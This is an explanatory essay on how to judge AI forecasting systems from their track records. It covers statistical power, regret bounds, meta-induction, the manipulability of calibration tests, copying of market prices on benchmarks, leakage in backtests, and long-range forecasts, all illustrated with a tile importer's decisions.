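Developers choosing between versions of a system face the same problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test of five ways to arrange copies of one Claude model, such as a panel with averaged answers or a group that had to reach agreement. The best arrangement scored 0.153 and the worst 0.181 (lower is better), but the difference wasn't statistically significant in a paired t-test on 94 shared questions. Confirming that the worst arrangement was worse would take roughly 390 to 480 questions, and most of the other comparisons would take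 1,100 to 2,500. Distinguishing one pair, whose scores differed by 0.0002, would take over a million.

### Questions that rise and fall together

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Paleka and colleagues point out that a single presidential election affects the answers to many political and economic questions, so a forecaster's score can depend on a few correct guesses. A system that was sure who would win, and happened to be right, might also score very well on questions about tariffs, the exchange rate and the choice of trade minister.

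Kotawala uses a standard correction. If questions come in clusters of $m$, and results within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 600 questions in clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the effective number is about 160. A record that looked nearly long enough to detect a gap of 0.017 is then less than a quarter of the length it needs to be. Adding questions about the same events hardly helps. Even with thousands of questions in each of the 60 clusters, the effective number could never exceed 200.

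Similarity between questions can change conclusions even on very large tests. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 academic questions. If the questions were independent, the test would be too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking to the 80% standard. Allowing for similarity between questions in the same subject raised the number to six. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) applies the same principle to systems that forecast numerical series, counting data sources, not individual series, as the independent units.

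Correlation between forecasters has a different effect. Li and colleagues found that on events after the models' training data ended, the squared errors of four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75. This makes the models easier to compare, because bad luck affects them all together and cancels out. But it also means the importer learns little when a second Claude model agrees with the first. The correlation was 0.53 even between Claude and Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

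She should also decide in advance when to judge the record. If she checks it after every question and stops as soon as the AI is significantly ahead, she is more likely to mistake luck for skill. In Kotawala's analysis, a test that allows for continual checking roughly doubles the threshold.

### Turning accuracy into weight

The importer has to use some probability for every decision, and she can shift gradually from her own forecasts towards the AI's as evidence builds up, without waiting for the AI to pass a significance test. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, studies how to do this. In the standard setup, which *MetaCURL* (2024) describes, several advisers each make a forecast in every round, and the learner takes a weighted average of their forecasts. The learner's regret relative to an adviser is the learner's total loss minus that adviser's.

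Exponential weighting is the best-known way to set the weights. Give each adviser $i$ a starting weight $v_i$, with the starting weights adding up to 1, and let $L_i$ be that adviser's total Brier score so far. The current weight is

$$w_i = \frac{v_i\,e^{-L_i/2}}{\sum_j v_j\,e^{-L_j/2}}.$$

Suppose the importer starts by giving the AI a weight of 1% and herself 99%. The AI averages 0.10 and she averages 0.16. After 100 questions her total is 6 points worse, so the AI's weight relative to hers has grown by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The odds go from 1:99 to about 20:99, which gives the AI a weight of about 17%.

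| Questions scored | AI's weight if it leads by 0.06 a question | AI's weight if it leads by 0.017 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 17% | 2% |
| 200 | 80% | 5% |
| 300 | 99% | 11% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | 62% |

If she had started at 50%, the larger lead would have taken the AI to 95% after only 100 questions. The starting weight matters most while the record is short, as in the pallet example.

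### What the weights guarantee

Exponential weighting comes with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the world or about the advisers' honesty. For every adviser $i$,

$$L_{\text{combined}} \le L_i + 2\ln(1/v_i).$$

If $N$ advisers start with equal weights, the combined forecast's total Brier score is at most $2\ln N$ worse than the best adviser's.

To prove the guarantee, let $W$ be the sum of all the terms $v_i e^{-L_i/2}$, which starts at 1. After each question, $W$ is multiplied by the weighted average of $e^{-(p_i-y)^2/2}$ over the advisers' forecasts $p_i$. For probabilities, the curve $e^{-(p-y)^2/2}$ bends downwards, so its value at the average forecast is at least the average of its values. Multiplying over all the questions gives $e^{-L_{\text{combined}}/2} \ge W$. Since $W$ is at least as large as any single term $v_i e^{-L_i/2}$, taking logarithms gives the result.

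The importer therefore risks very little by trying out an AI at 1% weight. If the AI is hopeless, her combined forecasts will score at most 0.02 worse in total than her own, however long the sequence is. If it is excellent, they will score at most 9.2 worse in total than the AI's. Over 10,000 questions, that is less than 0.001 a question. Over 100 questions, it is 0.092 a question, nearly as large as the AI's average score, so the guarantee of keeping up with the AI is very weak for short records.

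Weighting advisers by their records also helps to keep weak ones from making the combined result worse. In its spring contest, Metaculus combined the bots' forecasts without such weighting, and adding many weaker bots made the team clearly worse. Under exponential weighting, admitting all 173 bots instead of two would raise the total worst-case penalty only from 1.4 to 10.3 points.

Some advisers don't answer every question. Researchers call them sleeping experts, and measure regret relative to each one only over the rounds when it was active. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) proves a bound of the same form for them, which again depends on the logarithm of the starting weight. So an AI that forecasts elections but not shipping delays can still earn weight on elections.

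The log score gives a similar rule that multiplies each adviser's weight by the probability the adviser gave to what happened. This is Bayes' rule applied to the question of whose probabilities are right. An adviser who gives 0% to something that happens loses all weight permanently, whereas under the Brier rule the same mistake multiplies the unscaled weight by 0.61.

The guarantee covers the sum over a sequence of questions, so it doesn't protect the importer on any single one, such as the election. An allowance of 9.2 points leaves room for nine forecasts made with complete certainty that turn out to be wrong. The Brier score also counts a forecast with £100,000 at stake the same as one with £100 at stake. She could score the advisers in pounds instead, but the allowance would then grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. The guarantee also only keeps her close to the best adviser,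 so if none of them can beat 50% on some type of question, her weighted forecast won't either.

### Does past success justify any weight?

The importer has so far assumed that past accuracy is a reason to expect future accuracy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify this assumption without circular reasoning. Learning from experience has worked up to now, but concluding from this that it will keep working is itself learning from experience. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz believes that regret bounds offer a way around this problem. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that results about expert advice are central to his approach, which is called meta-induction.

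In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz starts from a theorem that someone who weights all available prediction methods by their past success will, in the long run, do about as well on average as the best of them. This holds in every possible world, even one where scientists fail and crystal balls work, because the crystal balls would gain the weight there. Schurz then observes that scientific methods have so far predicted much better than crystal balls, so a person who weights methods by success should rely on science at present. The argument avoids Hume's circle because a theorem justifies the weighting, not the past success of induction.

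Meta-induction fails in a world where every method fails. Schurz accepts this, and holds that a method can be the reasonable choice because it is the best one available, even if nobody can show that it will succeed.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2020), thinks the argument comes remarkably close to its goal. But it requires an identifiable scientific method with a clearly better record than its rivals. It also justifies sticking with induction only for now, since a rival that started doing better would gain weight. Sterkenburg's main challenge is that the basic theorem compares the learner with a fixed list of methods, but people keep inventing new ones. Eckhart Arnold had earlier objected that no strategy can be optimal against infinitely many alternatives.

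Schurz replied to both in 2021. People can only choose among methods they have access to, and the guarantee can be extended to a growing pool as long as the number of methods, $N$, grows more slowly than exponentially. This is because the average penalty after $T$ questions is about $2\ln N/T$, which still shrinks towards zero if $N$ grows like $T^2$, but not if $N$ doubles with every question. The pool can even be infinite if the starting weights are unequal and add up to 1. *Solomonoff induction* describes a log-score version that covers every prediction method a computer could run, with a fixed penalty for each, but no computer can carry out the combined method exactly.

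Another objection comes from the computer scientist David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every prediction method does equally well when averaged over all possible sequences of outcomes, with each sequence equally likely. Schurz answers that treating all sequences as equally likely already assumes that the past carries no information about the future. His guarantee holds for each sequence separately, so it doesn't depend on whether that assumption is true.

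Schurz's reply deals well with the large number of methods, but a new method has no successes to weigh. If a company offers the importer a new forecasting system, she can use meta-induction to adjust its weight as results come in, but not to choose its starting weight.

### Deferring completely, and when not to

At the far end of the scale is an adviser whose probability she would simply adopt. The philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman gave this a precise definition in 1988. A source is an expert function for someone if, for every event $A$ and every probability $x$,

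$$P(A \mid \text{the source gives } A \text{ probability } x) = x.$$

If the AI is an expert function for the importer, then when she learns that it gives Smith an 11% chance, she does too, whatever she thought before. If she gives Smith 30% before seeing the AI's forecast, she must also expect that forecast to be 30% on average. If she expects it to be lower on average, she should already have lowered her own figure.

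An AI can be the most accurate source available and still not qualify. If events to which it gives 11% happen only 5% of the time, the importer should read its 11% as 5%, even if her other sources are worse. The definition also doesn't cover what she should do when she knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose a friend at a polling firm tells her about an unpublished poll that is bad for Smith, with a result half as likely if Smith will win as if Smith will lose. The AI's odds of 11 to 89 become 5.5 to 89, or about 6%. That is below her 8% break-even point, so she should wait instead of ordering early. Even fairly weak private evidence could reverse the decision because the forecast was so close to the threshold. But if the AI had already taken the poll into account, adjusting for it again would count the same evidence twice.

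In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who deserve deference because they have more information from those who deserve it because they are better at judging evidence. If the AI is better at judging evidence, the importer should give it the poll and adopt its revised forecast. If its only advantage is having more information, she may be able to adjust the forecast just as well herself.

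A weighted average is a poor way to combine forecasts based on separate evidence. Suppose a forecaster and an AI both start at 50%, and each moves to 20% after seeing evidence the other hasn't seen. Any weighted average of their forecasts is 20%. But if the two bodies of evidence are independent given the outcome, each divides the odds by four. Together they reduce the odds from even to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

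## Can a forecaster build a good record without knowing much?

A forecaster who knows little can get a good record through luck, but this tends to become less likely as the record grows. Such a forecaster can do better by knowing how the record will be checked and choosing forecasts that will pass whatever happens.

Suppose a weather service checks only whether a forecaster's average stated chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a rule that always passes this test. In effect, the forecaster says 50% on the first day, then each day says 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. The sum of her forecasts never differs from the number of wet days by more than a half, because each wet day adds one to that sum the next day. After 100 days, her average forecast is within half a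 percentage point of the share of days on which it rained.

A calibration check is harder to pass without knowledge, because it tests each stated probability separately. If wet and dry days alternate, it never rains when this forecaster says 100%. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can still pass, on any sequence of wet and dry days, if she can choose her forecasts partly at random.

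### How to be calibrated about anything

The forecaster needs the randomness because an opponent who knew her rule could defeat any fixed one. He could make it rain whenever she was going to say less than 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time, so that every forecast was at least 50 percentage points off. If she draws her forecast at random, he can't tell which number will come up today, even if he knows her rule.

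*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather.

1. The forecaster can announce only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and the game lasts a large, fixed number of days. At the end she pays a penalty equal to the miscalibration part of her Brier score.
2. Imagine that Nature has to reveal its plan first, including any use of chance. She can then work out each day's probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10%. Over many days, it will rain on about 30% of the days she calls 30%, give or take five points for rounding. Her penalty is then at most about 0.05 squared, or 0.0025.
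3. In reality she never sees Nature's plan. But this is a game with finitely many options in which one side's loss is the other's gain, so the minimax theorem applies. If she has a good reply to every plan Nature could reveal, she also has a single randomised rule that does as well on average against all of them, without seeing any.

With finer probabilities and a longer game, she can bring the expected penalty as close to zero as she likes.

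Foster and Vohra report that it doesn't help the tester to add more checks, such as whether the forecasts are calibrated on Tuesdays or after three wet days. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out, all at once.

### Why a cleverer test fails too

Alvaro Sandroni, an economist, also proved a much more general result in 2003. It applies to any test that meets these conditions:

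- The test reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts.
- It is very likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they happen to be.
- The forecaster knows the test and can randomise.

If a test would probably pass anyone who stated the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The proof starts by supposing that the forecaster knows the process that generates the outcomes. Whatever that process is, it implies true probabilities, and a forecaster who stated them would probably pass. The minimax theorem then guarantees a strategy that works without knowing the process.

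Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can run forever and reject the forecaster at any point, provided the tests use only the forecasts and outcomes so far. Keeping the test secret isn't a reliable defence either. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and the result also covers such a mixture.

One solution is to drop the second condition and rule out some theories in advance. A tester who already knows a lot about how weather behaves can do this, but then she is relying on her own knowledge as well as the record. Another solution is to require a complete theory at the start, including forecasts such as "if it rains tomorrow, there is a 70% chance of rain the day after". *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that a test of complete theories can defeat an ignorant forecaster. But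 in a related version of the test, the forecaster may last an extremely long time before failing.

The theorems prove only that a winning strategy exists, and an ignorant forecaster may be unable to compute it. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a quick test that such a forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem hard enough that commercial encryption relies on it.

### Comparing forecasters with one another

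Testing two forecasters together changes the result. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify that forecaster to any desired precision within a fixed time.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others. An expert knows which days are which, and a charlatan says 50% every day. We can compare them by dividing the probability the expert gave to each day's actual weather by the probability the charlatan gave it. This ratio is 1.6 when the more likely weather occurs and 0.4 when it doesn't. After 50 days, the product of the daily ratios will typically be around 15,000 in the expert's favour.

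The charlatan can't reverse this with cleverer forecasts. If the expert's probabilities are true, the reciprocal of the same product has an average of 1 whatever the charlatan forecasts, so he has at most a 1 in 20 chance of finishing ahead by a factor of 20. He can avoid falling far behind only by giving almost the same forecasts as the expert, which makes his forecasts almost as useful.

Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) proposes a different comparison, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. If it rains every other day and the charlatan always says 50%, he passes an ordinary calibration check. But he fails this one, because it always rains on the days when the expert says 100%. The expert is certain to pass whatever the others do.

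Both results assume that one forecaster knows the truth. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that if no forecaster knows it, they can each still pass a comparative test designed to identify one who does. Nobody knows the true probability that Smith will win the tile importer's election, so a comparison can't certify any forecast as correct. It can still show which of two forecasters has done better, which is what the importer needs to choose between them.

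### Copying the market

A system can easily look knowledgeable by repeating a well-informed source. On ForecastBench, the prompt for each market question includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a model can copy that price. Dominus reports Good Judgment's complaint that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

That correlation suggests copying but doesn't prove it. Half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so competent forecasters would agree closely on many of them even if they worked separately. ForecastBench's organisers provide better evidence by running their own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. On the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores about 50, the models typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting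 the price itself would score 70.9, slightly better than the models. So nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions comes from the price.

The hedge fund Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* report found the same problem in the best system from ForecastBench's original tests. That system had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the market price in its prompt.

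A forecaster can score worse than the market and still have information the market lacks. Bridgewater tested its own system on 1,610 harder questions, where it scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). The best-scoring weighted average of the two gave the AI about a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone. This is good evidence that the system wasn't just copying the market, though somewhat weaker than the number of questions suggests, because they came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates.

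A tester can remove the benefit of copying by hiding the price and blocking the websites that show it, as Bridgewater did in these tests. Or she can give every forecaster the price and score only how much they improve on it, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. The second design suits the importer better. If there is a betting market on Smith, the importer can look up the price for free, so an AI is worth paying for only if it improves on that price.

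### Has anyone beaten the price?

Dominus applied the second design to ForecastBench's data in August 2026, using the benchmark's adjusted scores to compare entries with the market. The analysis covered the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. To estimate the uncertainty, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of each entry's questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score for each sample. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

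If all 527 entries were exactly as accurate as the market, about 26 would still pass an uncorrected 5% test for beating it. But 437 were clearly worse than the market even before correction, which leaves 90 that might have been about as accurate. Luck alone would let four or five of those 90 pass, and only three did. Cassi's system had the lowest p-value, 0.004, followed by the superforecasters with 0.017.

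Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of all discoveries. For just one of the 527 entries to pass, its p-value must be below about 0.0001, and neither Cassi nor the superforecasters came close. Even among the 90, it would have to be below about 0.0006.

Dominus's headline is slightly inaccurate, however. It refers to the price that entrants were "handed", but the analysis compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer. The newer price is more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. If Cassi's questions are typical, its lead over the price in the prompt was about 0.030, not 0.022. That would be roughly 3.3 standard errors, still short of the 3.7 that a lone winner would need. The analysis also used 2,000 samples, which can't give a p-value below 0.0005, so even a single brilliant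 entry would have failed the correction.

The choice of correction also affects the answer. Dominus corrected separately for entries that beat the market and entries that lost to it. Pooling the two groups would set the bar at a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, and both Cassi (about 0.008) and the superforecasters (about 0.034) would pass. But the bar would be that easy to clear only because so many entries lost to the market. Pooling allows for about 22 false discoveries among some 440, and both winners could be among them, so Dominus's separate correction is the better way to look for winners.

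Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters can fairly be judged without any correction, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had risen to the top on largely the same data. Luck could already have influenced that choice. A fair test would score the system on questions that resolve after July.

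### From $35 to $2 million

Stories of trading success raise the same problem, and there is no list of everyone who tried. At a conference in 2026, the founder of the forecasting startup Preseen told the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Someone whose AI had lost money would have been less likely to mention it.

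A trader without skill has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, and fees make it smaller. If 57,000 people with no skill each gambled $35 at fair odds until they either lost it all or reached $2 million, about one should succeed, because together they would start with about $2 million and fair bets don't change the expected total. Luck is an unlikely explanation unless tens of thousands of people were trying something similarly reckless.

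That calculation assumes the founder put in only $35. If he had added $20,000 along the way, the limit would rise to about 1 in 100, and if he had run several accounts and described only the best, it would rise further. The essay gives only his own version of events. To infer skill with confidence, we would need statements for every account, including deposits and fees, and a list of every bet with its price. The best evidence would be how often the bets paid out compared with the chances their prices implied. A contract priced at 40 cents has an implied 40% chance of paying out. If he bought 1,000 unrelated contracts at that price and half of them paid out, the result would be more than six standard errors above the expected 40%.

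Smaller returns are much easier to get without skill. Another founder in the essay said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. A fund manager with no skill can get an 80% chance of finishing 25% ahead by accepting a 20% chance of losing everything. Foster and Vohra note that fund managers can use derivatives to hide such a risk for a long time. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, therefore recommends reporting details beyond profits, such as trading costs, the worst losses and how much money the strategy could handle.

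Even if the Kalshi profits came from skill, it may not be the skill the importer wants. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, which is a different skill from forecasting a closely watched election. The founder doubted he could repeat the profits because his AI had already made the easy ones. Preseen's results in open contests were mixed. Its bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and first in a finance contest, but was about 40th partway through the summer Cup.

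Contests can also reward reckless forecasting when one election affects many questions. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win, and each of 100 policies has a 90% chance of being adopted if the first party wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster says 50% for each policy and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who bets on the first party and says 90% for every policy scores about 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses. The gambler's average score of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler finishes far ahead half the time. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single election can decide the ranking.

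### Backtests that give away the answer

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and described it as superhuman. On 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, the bot was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one question. The bot beat the crowd on the Brier score only after a statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts didn't get.

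Critics quickly found that the bot might have seen some of the answers. One question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. When a critic searched Google for news of such an attack dated before October 2023, the top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The researcher Danny Halawi then tried the bot on other questions and reported a Brier score of 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. Another user noticed that the bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance before 2040. These forecasts can't both be right, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. Leaked answers couldn't affect this check, since it doesn't depend on knowing the outcomes.

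Removing updated articles doesn't keep all later information out of search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page was that old, the search engine's ranking reflected what had become important since. They suggest using a dated archive with either a simple word-matching search or a search model from the period.

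The questions can give away answers too. Paleka and colleagues judged at least 10% of one set of backtest questions to be trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved. Questions written from later news stories can also hint at what happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date. They also advise relying on a model's release date rather than its stated knowledge cutoff, because the model may know about events after that cutoff.

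Bridgewater's 2025 *AIA Forecaster* report describes a serious attempt to control leakage. The researchers had a language model look for leaks in the search results, then checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. In that sample, the model had caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and raised 65 false alarms. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained leaks. In one case, a search for information about a company's shares as of July 2024 returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page.

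They then measured how much the leaks could have helped. Removing every flagged forecast raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. Obvious leaks are therefore unlikely to have produced the system's good score. But the language model was checking for explicit signs that the forecaster knew the outcome, so it could easily have missed the subtler leaks that Paleka and colleagues found in search rankings.

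When the researchers tried different models inside their system, the same checks discredited the one that appeared best. OpenAI's OSS-120b scored 0.108 on the harder questions, apparently beating both the other models and the market, but about 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions.

A prospective test eliminates leakage. Bridgewater's researchers ran one in August 2025 on 64 markets that closed within two weeks. Their system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Reliably detecting a gap that size would take about 1,700 questions, if scores varied as much from question to question as in Li and colleagues' Polymarket comparisons.

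## How far does a record carry over to new kinds of question?

Suppose the tile importer's forecasting system has answered 500 resolved questions and beaten her other sources by an average of 0.04 Brier points. It led by 0.06 on the 400 questions about economic data but trailed by 0.04 on the 100 about elections. Although the overall average is correct, relying on it would lead her to trust the wrong source about Smith.

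She can avoid the mistake by looking only at the election questions, but that leaves her a record one fifth as long. If she narrows the record further, to elections in her own country with a tariff at stake, she might have three questions left. This is the reference-class problem. Every question belongs to many groups, a forecaster's accuracy differs between them, and the most relevant group tends to have the fewest cases.

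Sometimes a forecaster has no record on the relevant kind of question. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would not change their minds about aliens, because they see no reason to expect skill at predicting elections to carry over to that question.

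Even when skill carries over to a new field, scores will differ because some fields are easier to predict than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares good forecasters with someone who always says 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. The good forecasters beat that by 0.13 points on Metaculus but by only 0.04 in sports, where leagues work hard to keep teams evenly matched. A score of 0.21 on football matches could therefore take as much skill as 0.12 on Metaculus.

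### Twenty-five years ahead

Most questions in the AI systems' records resolved within months. If the importer is considering a 25-year lease on a warehouse beside a port, she needs to know whether the systems' predictions stay accurate that far ahead.

The best evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

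| Average Brier score, all horizons | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On proliferation, the specialists beat both the non-specialists and a rule that always forecast the true base rate, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. On borders, specialist knowledge made no detectable difference, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as they did on proliferation when forecasts looked further ahead. So accuracy lasted longer in the subject where expertise already helped with short-range forecasts. Two subjects can't establish a general rule, but if the pattern does hold generally, the importer should look for a short-range record in the same subject as her long-range question.

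The proliferation result also rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Because the study asked about overlapping periods, those three countries produced ten "yes" outcomes, five of them from Pakistan's 1998 tests. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, which overstates the evidence. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, the period was fairly calm, and participants spent about a minute on each country.

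One check on long-range forecasts can be done immediately. If the risk of an event is constant, a forecaster who gives it a 20% chance within five years should give it 36% within ten and 67% within 25, because the chance that it hasn't happened falls by a fifth every five years. Most of the forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later figures too little, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the right pattern. The importer could ask an AI the same three questions. Consistent answers wouldn't show that the first number was right, though, and the risk may not be constant.

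### Asking a model from 1930

The Tetlock study covers only people, because language models couldn't make forecasts in 1997. Scoring predictions that people published decades ago wouldn't show how well AI predicts over long horizons either, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that many of those predictions are too vague to score. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggested testing AI over long horizons by training capable models only on old text and asking them what happened next.

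Several such models now exist, including one trained on English text from before 1931, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They used the model to calculate how improbable the wording was in short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

A model trained only on text up to 1930 would assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast from orbit partly because of its vocabulary, whether or not the model could have given sensible odds on space travel. Such scores are therefore not yet a forecasting record. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. These answers are wrong,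 but a handful is too few to show whether the model is well calibrated. Levine and colleagues plan proper tests of how its forecasts worsen as they reach further past 1930.

Such tests have three problems to overcome:

- Old text is hard to keep clean. The 1930 model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his first term, so later material slipped into its training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a set of 2,344 events partly to check whether their own model keeps to its cutoff.
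- These models are weaker than modern ones. The 1930 model does worse on standard tests than a twin trained on the modern web, even after its developers removed questions that made no sense in 1930. If it forecasts badly, we can't tell whether the future was unpredictable or the model was poor. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, therefore treat the accuracy of their own date-limited models as a conservative lower bound.
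- Always saying 50% is too easy a rival. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models a date and asked about economic growth. Picking a strong period and a weak one at random, a model that is only guessing will rank them correctly half the time. Models that could not have known the answers managed up to 64%, just from general expectations about dates and eras.

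According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), there is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask each model the same questions about 1950 and see how much the forecasts improve as the cutoff gets closer to that year. This would help separate the effect of forecasting further ahead from the difficulty of the questions. But no method can supply more history to test on, and the years from 1931 to 2026 contain fewer than four separate 25-year periods. A single war or depression affects most of the questions in each period.

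### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters may struggle with questions about AI progress as well as with long horizons. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. Its main example is from that summer, when they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems in 2000, and only one had been solved.

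On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a second Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. It then announced a solution to a third, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports that a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross is examining the 1,147-page solution. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, says he developed the proof with Anthropic's AI over about six weeks and that several independent mathematicians have confirmed it.

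The 5% forecast could still prove right, depending on how the question was worded. The Clay Institute's rules require publication and a two-year wait, so a question about the prize would resolve "no" for 2026. The answer to a question about AI working alone would be disputed, because Alpöge supplied the original strategy for the Riemann proof. He and Tristan Buckmaster had also spent about a year on the fluid-flow problem, and Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reports their allegation that OpenAI learned of their work and raced to beat them. But in the ordinary sense, AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, so a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90.

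A single event that happens despite a 5% forecast proves little. Suppose the importer began with a 20% suspicion that the usual methods fail for AI, and that if they do, events given 5% happen 30% of the time. The miss is then six times as likely if the methods fail as if they work. Her odds go from 1:4 to 6:4, which raises her suspicion from 20% to 60%. That increase is too large, because people picked out this forecast to discuss after it had failed.

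Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that forecasters may have no special problem with AI. All AI capabilities tend to advance together, so forecasters who underestimate the general pace in one year will miss on dozens of questions at once. That would be a single piece of bad luck, and their accuracy would then return to normal. Others suspect the forecasters' method. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works for coups and recessions. But AI had solved no Millennium problems before 2026, so a forecaster who started from zero could hardly reach a forecast of 50%.

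Correlation explains why many forecasts fail in the same year, but not why they fail in the same direction year after year. A good forecaster who was too low last year has seen the results and adjusted, so this year she should be as likely to be too high as too low. Even if each year from 2022 to 2026 counts as only one observation, the chance of being too low five years in a row would be 1 in 32 if either direction were equally likely.

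However, 2025 doesn't fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds one clear underestimate among that year's questions on AI test scores, of 20 percentage points on the cybersecurity test Cybench. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecast as about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Without 2025, the chance of at least four low years in five is 6 in 32, or 19%, so luck could easily explain the result.

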